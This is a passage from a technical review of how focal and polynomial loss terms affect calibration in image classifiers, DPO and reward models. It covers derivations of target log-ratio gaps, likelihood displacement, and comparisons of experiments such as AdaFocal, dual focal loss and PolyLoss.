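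Shah and colleagues created such a case by reducing each image in MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, to two coarse features with four levels each. This left only 16 possible inputs, so each came with many labels. They trained a network with $\gamma=1$ to predict whether the digit was a 1, and its outputs matched the theoretical focal target to within 0.017. Charoenphakdee and colleagues applied their recovery formula to a 110-layer network that saw full images. The formula improved calibration on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, but worsened it on the smaller CIFAR-10. Because the formula is exact at the focal target, its failure on CIFAR-10 is good evidence that the network had not reached the target there. The formula also became less useful as they shrank the training set or enlarged the network.

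Losses that aim at the same probability still approach it at different speeds. In gradient descent on a single score with one fixed label, the size of the gradient near $p=1$ is close to $1-p$ under cross-entropy, $(1+\gamma)(1-p)^{\gamma+1}$ under focal loss and $(1+\varepsilon)(1-p)$ under polynomial loss. After $t$ steps, $1-p$ is therefore proportional to $1/t$ for cross-entropy, which agrees with the rate that Soudry and colleagues found for linear classifiers, and to $t^{-1/(\gamma+1)}$ for focal loss. To get from $p=0.9$ to $p=0.99$, focal loss with $\gamma=2$ needs roughly 1,200 times as many steps as cross-entropy, while polynomial loss with $\varepsilon=8$ needs about a ninth as many. In practice, training on focal loss stops long before the model becomes as confident as it would under cross-entropy. The stopping point depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and any penalty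 on large weights, which the calculation of the target probability leaves out.

For two classes, the effects on speed and on the target at least move confidence in the same direction. Focal loss and negative $\varepsilon$ lower confidence through both effects, and positive $\varepsilon$ raises it through both. Leng and colleagues observed the expected shifts on ImageNet-21K, which has nearly 22,000 classes. The average probability of the correct class rose with $\varepsilon=1$ and fell with $\varepsilon=-1$. Positive values gave the best accuracy there, where they suspected that the cross-entropy model was not confident enough, and $\varepsilon=-1$ worked best in an object detector that had been too confident. They measured accuracy and not calibration error, so these results confirm which way $\varepsilon$ moves confidence but don't show whether calibration improved.

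## Mathematical analysis of what carries over to reward models and DPO

The two-class target probabilities apply unchanged to reward models and DPO. The user of a classifier can rescale its probabilities after training and keep the same classifier. But in DPO, the preference probability depends on how far the language model has moved from its reference model, so a loss with a different target probability leads to a different language model.

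### From target probabilities to log-ratio gaps

As before, let $\rho(y)$ be the tuned model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The log-ratio gap is $g=\log\rho(A)-\log\rho(B)$, and DPO's preference probability is $\sigma(\beta g)$. A target probability $p$ therefore corresponds to the gap

$$g=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a true preference of 0.7, the target gap under plain DPO is about 8.5, which makes the odds of A against B about 4,800 times those under the reference model. The focal target (0.58 for $\gamma=2$) gives a gap of 3.2 and a factor of 24, and the polynomial target (0.92 for $\varepsilon=8$) gives a gap of 25 and a factor of about 70 billion. The change per token is much smaller in a long response. If the whole gap came from raising the probabilities of 200 tokens of A by the same factor, each would rise by about 4 per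 cent under plain DPO, 1.6 per cent with the focal term and 13 per cent with the polynomial term.

| Target gap ($\beta=0.1$) if the true preference is | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 4.1 | 8.5 | 22 |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 1.5 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=2$ | 7.8 | 15 | 32 |
| Polynomial, $\varepsilon=8$ | 16 | 25 | 43 |

The focal gaps are the plain DPO gaps divided by about 2.7. Plain DPO with $\beta=0.27$ would have almost the same targets, so adding this focal term changes the ideal policy in nearly the same way as raising $\beta$. Someone who trained with the focal term at $\beta=0.1$ could also roughly recover the true preference probabilities by computing them with $\beta=0.27$.

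No single change of $\beta$ reproduces the polynomial term, because the term stretches the gap by a factor that depends on the true preference. With $\varepsilon=8$, the gap grows almost fourfold at a true preference of 0.6, threefold at 0.7 and twofold at 0.9. The proportional increase over plain DPO is largest on pairs that divide annotators almost evenly.

In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) added the polynomial term to DPO for image and video generators and called the result Poly-DPO. They recommend a positive coefficient for datasets with conflicting preferences, where 8 worked best for them, arguing that it concentrates training on uncertain pairs. The term's gradient is largest on undecided pairs, but its size relative to plain DPO's gradient is largest on pairs the model already ranks confidently. Datasets with many conflicting preferences also contain many near-ties, for which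 the term's target is badly overconfident. The advice may still be right for image quality, which is what they measured.

A more general result supports the comparison with $\beta$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write DPO and several relatives as a function $f$ of the scaled gap $\beta g$ and expand it around zero, where the policy still matches the reference model on the pair. The first-order term favours a wider gap and the second-order term penalises its square. The strength of the penalty relative to the first-order term is

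$$\beta\,\left|\frac{f''(0)}{f'(0)}\right|.$$

This comes to $0.5\beta$ for plain DPO, $1.34\beta$ for the focal term with $\gamma=2$, and $0.1\beta$ for the polynomial term with $\varepsilon=8$. Near the start of training, the focal term therefore holds the policy to the reference 2.7 times as strongly as plain DPO, and the polynomial term a fifth as strongly. The expansion only requires a smooth loss, so it applies here even though Tang and colleagues developed their framework for convex losses and neither focal loss nor polynomial loss with $\varepsilon=8$ is convex everywhere.

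Their experiments suggest that much of the difference between losses disappears once $\beta$ is tuned. They trained summarisation models with six losses and many values of $\beta$, and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The best win rates were similar and came at similar distances from the reference model, though at different values of $\beta$. An experiment that adds a focal or polynomial term without changing $\beta$ may therefore partly measure a change in the effective $\beta$.

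### What changes for a reward model

Tang and colleagues also proved that a policy which minimises one of these losses is the optimal policy for a reward model that minimises the same loss. The results for DPO therefore carry over to the older method of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning. With the focal term, the reward model's loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0.32 when the true difference is 0.85. Reinforcement learning divides rewards by $\beta$, so rewards that are 2.7 times too small have the same effect on the optimal policy as a $\beta$ that is 2.7 times too large.

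A reward model gives each response a single number, so its reward differences have to add up, a constraint that an ordinary two-class problem doesn't have. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 70 per cent prefer B to C, and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Then 84 per cent prefer A to C, and the true differences are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.69, which is consistent. With $\varepsilon=8$ the polynomial targets are 2.50, 2.50 and 3.69. No set of rewards can match all three, because the first two add up to 5.00, so the fitted rewards are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The focal targets, at 0.32, 0.32 and 0.63, are consistent to two decimal places, because the focal term shrinks all moderate differences by nearly the same factor.

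This also limits the recovery formula, since a reward model fitted to several conflicting targets may not match any of them. The formula should still work approximately for the focal term, but for a large $\varepsilon$ it can fail even with unlimited data.

### The inverted focal term

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, reversed the direction of the focal term. Plain DPO pushes hardest on misranked pairs, and earlier work had found that it seldom corrects them, so Liu and colleagues wanted to spend less of the training on those pairs. They first replaced $(1-p)^\gamma$ with $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$. This often produced invalid gradients, and they settled on what they describe as an approximation:

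$$L_{\text{inv}}=-p^{\gamma}\log p.$$

They used $\gamma=0.05$ throughout. The multiplier on the cross-entropy push is

$$m(p)=p^{\gamma}(1+\gamma\log p),$$

which at $\gamma=0.05$ is 0.79 for $p=0.1$, 0.93 for $p=0.5$ and 0.99 for $p=0.9$. This is a mild change. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting weights as bell-shaped, with the peak at reward margins close to zero. The exact peak is at about $p=0.1$, so the loss still pushes harder on moderately misranked pairs than on undecided ones. It is only on badly misranked pairs that the weight falls away.

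With this multiplier, the balance condition for a true preference of 0.7 gives a minimum at $p=0.72$, so the inverted focal term makes the target slightly overconfident, as expected. At $\beta=0.1$, the gap rises from 8.5 to 9.4.

But this minimum is only local. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability $p$ of the observed preference approaches zero, which stops a model from claiming certainty when some labels disagree. The inverted focal loss stays bounded because $p^\gamma$ shrinks faster than $-\log p$ grows. As $p$ decreases from 1, the loss rises to a maximum of $1/(e\gamma)$ at $p=e^{-1/\gamma}$ and then falls back to zero, so a completely confident mistake receives no penalty. For a pair with a true preference of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.58 at the local minimum of $p=0.72$ but zero at both $p=0$ and $p=1$. Complete certainty in either response, even the less popular one,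 therefore gives a lower expected loss than an estimate close to the true preference.

At $\gamma=0.05$ this hardly matters in practice. The expected loss starts to fall towards certainty only beyond a score difference of about 20, and drops below 0.58 only at about 72. With $\beta=0.1$, these correspond to log-ratio gaps of 200 and 720. Training starts at a gap of zero and is unlikely to cross this barrier on a pair with plenty of mixed labels. However, the barrier quickly moves closer to zero as $\gamma$ grows.

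| $\gamma$ | Local minimum for a true preference of 0.7 | Probability above which the expected loss falls towards certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.999999998 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.99995 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | none | none |

For a 70–30 pair, the local minimum and the barrier meet and disappear just above $\gamma=0.25$, and gradient descent from 0.5 would then take the pair all the way to certainty. Pairs with a stronger majority lose their minimum at a lower $\gamma$, and a pair with a true preference of 0.9 already has none at $\gamma=0.2$. Even an evenly split pair has no stable minimum at 0.5 once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.42. Typical values for ordinary focal loss, such as 2, would be unsuitable here because at $\gamma=1$ the gradient already reverses for any pair with $p$ below 0.37, so training would make those misranked pairs worse.

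The false minima come from the approximation. With the original factor $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$, the expected loss still goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and for $\gamma=0.05$ the minimum is at about 0.71. Liu and colleagues gave up this protection to get stable gradients.

They also argue that their loss curbs overconfidence in incorrect rankings. Their support for this is an inequality,

$$L_{\text{inv}}\le\gamma H(p)+(1-\gamma)L_{\text{DPO}},$$

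where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the preference probability. This mirrors the entropy bound for ordinary focal loss and has the same weakness, since a bound on a loss doesn't locate its minimum. The sign of the entropy term is also wrong for their purpose. Minimising the right-hand side would reduce entropy and so make the probabilities more extreme. The gradient points the same way, because a pair that the model gets confidently wrong receives less correction than under plain DPO. The term may still improve responses, and Liu and colleagues report higher benchmark scores, but the mathematics gives no reason to expect better calibration from it.

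### One label per pair

All the gaps so far assume that many annotators have judged each pair, but preference datasets usually contain one verdict per pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that if one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward difference. DPO's optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. A few more labels don't help much, since with a true preference of 0.8, three annotators all agree 52 per cent of the time.

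The problem appeared in an experiment with a policy over three responses and one comparison for each pair. One response beat both of the others, and DPO drove its probability to 1 at every regularisation strength tested. On another dataset, DPO drove the probability of a response that had never won a comparison to 0.

As with single-label photographs, the focal and polynomial terms change how fast the gap widens but don't limit how wide it gets. In gradient descent on a single score difference, a focal term divides the long-run growth by $\gamma+1$. A polynomial term with positive $\varepsilon$ adds an amount to the score difference that approaches $\log(1+\varepsilon)$, but it doesn't lastingly speed up growth. After 1,000 steps of size one, at $\beta=0.1$, the gap is about 69 for plain DPO, 29 for the focal term with $\gamma=2$ and 91 for the polynomial term with $\varepsilon=8$. The inverted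 focal term with $\gamma=0.05$ stays close to plain DPO because its multiplier is nearly 1 once the model ranks the pair correctly.

Real models fall somewhere between the cases of one label per pair and many labels per pair. Because they share weights across pairs, conflicting labels on similar pairs have some of the same effect as many labels on the same pair.

Some other losses set a finite gap even for a single label. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, present them as variations on one classification problem. Plain DPO is cross-entropy with a label of 1 for the preferred response. Label-smoothed DPO, also called conservative DPO, keeps cross-entropy but lowers the label, for instance to 0.9. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed as their remedy, uses a squared loss:

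$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\left(g-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is the gap between the preferred and the rejected response and $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is lowest at a gap of 5, and if training overshoots, the loss pulls the gap back. (Tang and colleagues scale the loss differently, which doubles the gap for the same coefficient.)

| $\beta=\tau=0.1$ | Target gap with one label | Target gap with many labels, 70% for A | Preference probability at the second gap |
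|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | unlimited | 8.5 | 0.70 |
| Label-smoothed DPO, label 0.9 | 22 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| IPO | 5 | 2 | 0.55 |

A finite gap can still be miscalibrated. With one label per pair, the target preference probability is 0.9 for every pair under label-smoothed DPO and 0.62 under IPO, whether the comparison was obvious or evenly balanced. These targets would be calibrated only if the observed labels agreed with the wider population of annotators at the same rates. Like the $\gamma$ of focal loss, the amount of smoothing is a guess about average overconfidence that has to be checked on held-out pairs.

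With many labels, IPO's gap $g$ can be converted to the true preference probability, but the formula differs from DPO's. For two responses, the probability is $0.5+\tau g$, so with $\tau=0.1$ the gap of 2 converts back to 0.7. Using DPO's formula, $\sigma(\tau g)$, would give about 0.55 and wrongly make IPO look underconfident.

A small target gap can also leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO aims for a fixed improvement over the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, even a perfect IPO solution doesn't reverse the order. DPO with a focal term has the same problem. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response, but the reference model favours the other by 5 units of log-probability. The plain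 DPO gap of 8.5 is large enough to reverse the order, but the focal gap of 3.2 isn't.

In the older method, which trains a separate reward model, that model helps keep reward gaps from growing without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models underfit in practice because developers regularise them, and so never reach the infinite rewards that fitting single labels would require. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so the slower growth under a focal term is more useful there, at least in principle.

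### Why a calibrated preference does not give a calibrated answer

Even a perfect preference probability gives little information about the probability of an answer. The DPO loss depends only on how much the difference between two responses' log-probabilities has shifted from its value under the reference model, and adding a focal or polynomial term doesn't change that.

In an example from Asadi and colleagues, the reference model assigns 0.02 to the preferred response and 0.01 to the rejected one, $\beta$ is 1, and the smoothed label is 10/11. The loss is lowest whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (Their paper has 0.0002 for the last number, which would make the ratio 5.) The preference probability is 0.91 in both cases, but both responses have become more likely in the first case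 and less likely in the second, where 99.9 per cent of the probability is on responses that no annotator compared.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an example of the second kind of outcome in *MaPPO*. A reward model had scored two correct solutions to a simple arithmetic problem 0.95 and 0.91. After DPO, the log-probability of the preferred solution had fallen from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29 to 322, so the training was a success judged by the loss. This is a single pair, but Lan and colleagues cite several studies that found both probabilities falling.

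Likelihood displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability. The loss allows it but does not cause it by itself. If every complete response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred response would always gain probability. Displacement must therefore arise because a network uses the same weights for all responses and generates them one token at a time.

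One proposed mechanism is the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an option under softmax, its probability goes mostly to the most likely option. Suppose the next token has three options with probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and a training step of size one pushes down the last. The probabilities become 0.966, 0.028 and 0.007. The middle option loses more than half its probability, although the step didn't target it. In DPO this can happen at each token of the rejected response. The preceding text there usually differs from that of the preferred response, so the upward push on the preferred response doesn't cancel the effect. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) reviews other explanations, including similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses and unequal rates of change in their probabilities.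 Where the lost probability goes matters especially when the preferred response is a refusal.

Focal and polynomial terms can affect displacement only indirectly. A focal term weakens the gradient once the model ranks a pair correctly, which limits how long the probability of the rejected response keeps falling. A positive $\varepsilon$ in the polynomial term keeps the gradient strong for longer. Neither term includes anything that would restore the probability of the preferred response after it falls.

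Xie and colleagues go further and argue that DPO has to make the model overconfident in preferred outputs to rank pairs well. This is too strong as a general claim, since Lan and colleagues' preferred solution became far less likely. It is more plausible for short answers, where two or three candidates hold nearly all the probability, so one candidate's probability can rise substantially only if the others' falls.

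### The reference model as an anchor

The best objection to this argument is that DPO has a reference model to prevent such drift. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an objective that penalises divergence from the reference, and the solution of that objective fixes the probability of every response, not just the ratio between the two responses in a pair. If the loss and the objective are equivalent, the loss should fix the absolute probabilities too.

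The equivalence depends on which responses the comparisons cover. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique optimum when the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce. Without that coverage, the optimum may not be unique. In their example, there are three possible responses and only the first two are compared, so any policy with the right probability ratio between those two is optimal, whatever probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both DPO and IPO, and concludes that the intended penalty on divergence fails when there are too few constraints. Language models always have too few, because a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt, out of more possible responses than anyone could list.

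Guo, Li and Chen located the problem inside the DPO loss, whose expected value they rewrote as the sum of two parts. One part raises the log-probability of responses that tend to win and lowers that of responses that tend to lose. The other is a regulariser that compares the implicit rewards of two responses and is lowest when they are equal. Over all possible pairs, the regulariser is lowest only if the policy equals the reference model. DPO computes it only over the labelled pairs, where it stays the same if both responses lose probability by the same factor.

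The regulariser doesn't depend on the labels, so in principle one can restore it in full. Guo, Li and Chen proved that if the resulting objective has an optimum, the probability of every unlabelled response changes by the same factor relative to the reference model, while winners change by a larger factor and losers by a smaller one. With a single labelled pair, the preferred response must then gain probability, because otherwise the probabilities would sum to less than one. Summing over all responses is impossible, so their method treats the unlabelled ones as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled ones. Asadi and colleagues propose a simpler fix, a penalty that keeps the sum of the pair's two log-probabilities near its original value. If the sum stayed exactly constant, the preferred response's probability would have to rise and the rejected one's would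 have to fall.

The objection has more force as a claim about training than about the optimum. Training starts at the reference model and usually stops early, so the policy may never reach the distant solutions that the loss allows. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's squared loss also discourages large departures of the log-ratios from those of the reference model. Tang and colleagues examined how far this protection goes and showed that the true divergence penalty acts on responses the policy generates, whereas DPO and related methods act on responses in the dataset. In their summarisation experiments, the two measures of distance moved together when $\beta$ was large and the policy stayed close to the reference, but the link weakened when $\beta$ was small.

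The anchor therefore holds best when the gaps are small. This favours a focal term, which has smaller targets and slower growth, and counts against a large positive $\varepsilon$. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model anchors the policy more firmly than either, because it applies the penalty to the policy's own responses.

Yet even a perfect anchor would not keep answers calibrated. Take a kind of question with only two possible answers, so that no probability can move to a third. Suppose the reference model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is correct 70 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of annotators prefer it. The ideal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 11,000:1, which is an answer probability of 0.9999. This is 30 percentage points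 too high, even though the preference probability is exactly right.

With the focal term, the answer probability would be 0.98, and with the polynomial term at $\varepsilon=8$ it would be within $10^{-11}$ of 1. Raising $\beta$ to 1 in plain DPO lowers the answer probability to 0.84. In this example, only a preference target of exactly 0.5 would leave the reference model's calibrated answer unchanged.

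## Controlled experiments on classifiers

Whether a focal or polynomial term improves calibration depends on how overconfident a network is when trained with plain cross-entropy, which only experiments can show. Nearly all the controlled experiments use image classifiers trained from scratch. Focal loss greatly improved calibration in some of these classifiers, but most of the gain disappears after temperature scaling, and focal loss made calibration much worse in others.

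### The founding comparison

Most of the evidence for focal loss as a calibration method comes from *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, which compared several losses on 11 pairs of dataset and network. Nine pairs combined CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes) with networks of 26 to 121 layers. The other two used text datasets, 20 Newsgroups (forum posts labelled by topic) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST (sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative).

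The experiments compared focal loss with cross-entropy, label smoothing, Brier loss (the Brier score used for training) and maximum mean calibration error (MMCE). MMCE adds a smooth estimate of the calibration error to cross-entropy, so that gradient descent can reduce the calibration error directly. One version of focal loss used $\gamma=3$ throughout. The other used $\gamma=5$ when the correct class had a probability below 0.2 and $\gamma=3$ otherwise. With these values, the crossover with the cross-entropy gradient, described earlier, occurs at a probability of 0.2 to 0.25.

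Averaging the published figures over the 11 pairs gives the following, with ECE in per cent.

| Loss | Mean ECE | Mean ECE after temperature scaling | Pairs that beat cross-entropy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8 | 2.7 | – |
| MMCE | 10.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Label smoothing (0.05) | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Brier loss | 5.3 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Focal, $\gamma=3$ | 4.8 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Focal, schedule | 4.0 | 1.7 | 11 |

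For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the focal schedule cut the ECE from 17.5 to 4.5. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 3.4 for cross-entropy and 2.0 for the schedule. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, the schedule's advantage after scaling was at most 0.4 points, and for ResNet-110 it was 0.02. Accuracy changed little. The schedule's test error was within 0.8 points of cross-entropy's in nine pairs, 1.9 points lower in one and 1.3 points higher on 20 Newsgroups.

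The training curves of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 show where the improvement came from. Under cross-entropy, the test loss started to rise after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. All of the rise came from misclassified images, as the network became increasingly confident in its mistakes. The rise was much smaller under focal loss. Stopping the cross-entropy run early, at its best validation ECE, improved its calibration but gave a significantly higher test error. Focal loss still had better ECE and accuracy under each of the three stopping rules tested.

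SST, the only task with two classes, is the exception in this comparison. Its ECE was 7.4 with cross-entropy, 9.2 with the focal schedule and 16.1 with $\gamma=3$. The best temperature was 1.8 for the cross-entropy network, which was therefore overconfident, and 0.5 for the network trained with $\gamma=3$, which was badly underconfident.

Komisarenko and Kull's two-class approximation predicts this failure rather well. Under it, focal loss with $\gamma=3$ shrinks a score difference by a factor of about 3.7. Dividing 1.8 by 3.7 gives 0.49, almost exactly the temperature that the focal network needed. The same formula suggests that $\gamma=1$ would have been about right. This is one network on one dataset, and the calculation assumes that overfitting inflates scores equally under both losses, which fitted poorly on CIFAR-100. Still, a preference pair is a two-class problem, and $\gamma=3$ was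 the fixed value that worked best on the validation data overall.

### AdaFocal and the choice of γ

Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, measured calibration separately at each level of confidence. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\gamma$ and sorted its validation predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal size. The lowest overall ECE came from $\gamma=4$, but the best value differed between bins. In the least confident bin, only $\gamma=4$ and $\gamma=5$ did well, and $\gamma=3$ left the network overconfident. In a middle bin, $\gamma=3$ was about right, while 4 and 5 made the network underconfident.

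Their method, AdaFocal, adjusts $\gamma$ during training. Every bin starts with $\gamma=1$. After each pass through the data, the method measures the mean confidence $C$ and the accuracy $A$ of each bin on validation data and updates the bin's value:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}}=\gamma_{\text{old}}\,e^{\,C-A}.$$

If a bin has a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75, its $\gamma$ grows by about 10 per cent per pass and doubles in seven passes. $\gamma$ stops changing once confidence and accuracy agree. Each training example gets the $\gamma$ of the bin that contains its correct-class probability. This assumes that training and validation confidence move together within a bin, as they did in the runs Ghosh and colleagues checked.

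Lowering $\gamma$ to zero turns focal loss into cross-entropy, which doesn't help a network that is underconfident even when trained with cross-entropy. When a bin's $\gamma$ falls below 0.2, AdaFocal therefore switches to the inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^{\gamma}\log p$, which gives more weight to examples the network already gets right. Despite the name, this loss differs from the inverted focal term in FocalPO. The factor $(1+p)^\gamma$ never falls below 1, so the penalty for a confident mistake still has no upper limit.

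The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling for five of their 15 pairs.

| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal schedule | AdaFocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.2 / 2.1 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 0.7 / 0.4 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.2 / 3.7 | 5.6 / 3.0 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.9 / 1.5 | 16.8 / 2.6 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Convolutional network, 20 Newsgroups | 18.6 / 4.1 | 8.9 / 2.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |
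| BERT, 20 Newsgroups | 8.5 / 4.5 | 8.6 / 3.9 | 4.0 / 3.7 |

The ImageNet result is the most important correction to the founding study. The network was already well calibrated with cross-entropy, and the focal schedule made it underconfident in every bin. The other two ImageNet networks behaved the same way, with an ECE of about 19 under the schedule and less than 2 under cross-entropy. On all three, focal loss remained worse than cross-entropy after scaling. AdaFocal ended up using the inverse focal loss in every ImageNet bin except the most confident one, whereas on CIFAR-10 it raised $\gamma$ to around 20, its upper limit, in the low-confidence bins.

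AdaFocal needs labelled validation data throughout training, so the fair comparison is with cross-entropy plus temperature scaling, which also needs such data. AdaFocal without any scaling had the lower ECE in 14 of the 15 pairs. This is good evidence that correcting each confidence range separately can correct miscalibration that a single temperature can't. It is much weaker evidence for focal loss with a fixed $\gamma$, whose best value also varied between networks in Kimura and Naganuma's experiments.

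### Dual focal loss and underconfidence

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) tried to fix the underconfidence without validation data. Ordinary focal loss uses only the probability $p$ of the correct class. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5. The network may be torn between two classes, with 0.49 on a single rival, or it may have spread the other half thinly over many classes. Focal loss treats these cases alike. Dual focal loss adds the largest probability below that of the correct class, $p_r$, to the weight:

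$$L_{\text{dual}}=-(1-p+p_r)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

With $\gamma=2$ and a true-class probability of 0.5, the weight is 0.98 when another class has probability 0.49, and 0.26 when every other class has 0.01 or less. Ordinary focal loss would give 0.25 in both cases. The network therefore keeps learning from examples where another class is almost as probable as the true one, which widens the gap between the top two classes.

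Dual focal loss without temperature scaling had a lower ECE than cross-entropy with it on all ten pairs of dataset and network. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 1.1 compared with 3.4. The best temperature for dual focal loss was 1.0 in all ten cases. Dual focal loss and AdaFocal each had the lower calibration error in four of eight comparisons, and a combination of the two had the lowest in seven. Tao and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so the smaller differences may be noise. Part of the gain may come from weakening the focal term in general. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, adding a constant 0.1 instead of $p_r$ reduced the ECE from 1.55 to 1.15, while adding 0.2 raised it to 2.10 and adding $p_r$ reduced it to 0.46.

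This idea does not help with preference pairs. With two classes, the rival of a correctly ranked response always has probability $p_r = 1-p$, so the weight is $(2-2p)^\gamma$, which is the ordinary focal weight times a constant. In a misranked pair, no class ranks below the correct one. If $p_r$ then counts as zero, the weight is $(1-p)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, the loss would undesirably jump fourfold as a pair went from misranked to correctly ranked.

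### The recalibration objection

Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that overconfidence is not a concern if a temperature can correct it afterwards, so networks should be compared after correction. In that comparison, they found that cross-entropy usually did best. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small text network on 20 Newsgroups, five times each. For each alternative loss, they picked the coefficient that gave the lowest ECE on the test data before correction.

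| Dataset and focal $\gamma$ | Cross-entropy ECE, before / after scaling | Focal ECE, before / after scaling | Accuracy, cross-entropy / focal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 1 | 3.03 / 0.72 | 1.01 / 0.80 | 95.0 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 | 6.43 / 0.95 | 3.00 / 1.39 | 90.5 / 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 19.53 / 1.35 | 2.34 / 2.14 | 64.6 / 60.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 | 20.82 / 3.11 | 3.82 / 3.77 | 72.9 / 59.2 |

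Cross-entropy also beat focal loss on all four datasets with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with its bin's accuracy on validation data.

Their explanation is that penalising confidence destroys information. They measured how hard each training image was by the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Under cross-entropy, the largest scores covered a wide range and still partly separated easy images from hard ones. Label smoothing squeezed the scores into a narrow band in which the groups overlapped, and focal loss did so to a lesser degree. Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same number, so it can't restore a lost distinction. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with these losses were still overconfident on their least certain predictions after scaling, which fits what Ghosh and colleagues found in their lowest bin.

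The objection holds for label smoothing, which had a higher ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling in all 11 pairs of the original comparison, 13 of Ghosh and colleagues' 15 pairs, and all four of Wang and colleagues' datasets.

After scaling, the focal loss schedule beat cross-entropy in all 11 pairs of the original comparison and in 12 of the 15 in the AdaFocal study by Ghosh and colleagues, where it did worse only on ImageNet. The older losses have identical test errors, to two decimals, on the CIFAR networks in both studies, so Ghosh and colleagues probably measured the same trained networks, which makes the two results less independent. Tao and colleagues state that they also reused some of these networks.

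Wang and colleagues probably used too high a $\gamma$ for their networks, which may partly explain the disagreement. As the table above shows, their focal networks lost 2.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and almost 14 on 20 Newsgroups, whereas accuracy barely moved in the original comparison. They chose the $\gamma$ with the lowest calibration error before temperature scaling. This favors a $\gamma$ strong enough to cancel all of the overconfidence, even though temperature scaling could have done that without reducing accuracy. When they tried other values on 20 Newsgroups, $\gamma=1$ gave the lowest ECE after scaling of any loss, including cross-entropy. The objection that focal loss always leaves a network harder to recalibrate is therefore wrong, but it seems that choosing $\gamma$ to make the uncorrected probabilities look good can damage the network.

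Temperature scaling also narrowed the average gap in calibration error between cross-entropy and the focal schedule, from about 8 points to about 1 in the original comparison. Anyone with held-out data can therefore get most of the benefit of focal loss by fitting a single temperature to an existing network.

### What the PolyLoss experiments measured

Leng and colleagues tested the polynomial term on large networks and practical tasks, using training settings that other researchers had tuned for the existing losses.

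| Task and network | $\varepsilon$ | Measure | Existing loss | With polynomial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, EfficientNetV2-L | 2 | accuracy | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet after fine-tuning, EfficientNetV2-L | 2 | accuracy | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Object detection in photographs, Mask R-CNN | −1 | average recall | 47.2 | 49.7 |
| Car detection from laser scans, PointPillars | −1 | average precision | 63.3 | 63.7 |
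| Pedestrian detection from laser scans, PointPillars | −1 | average precision | 68.9 | 69.6 |

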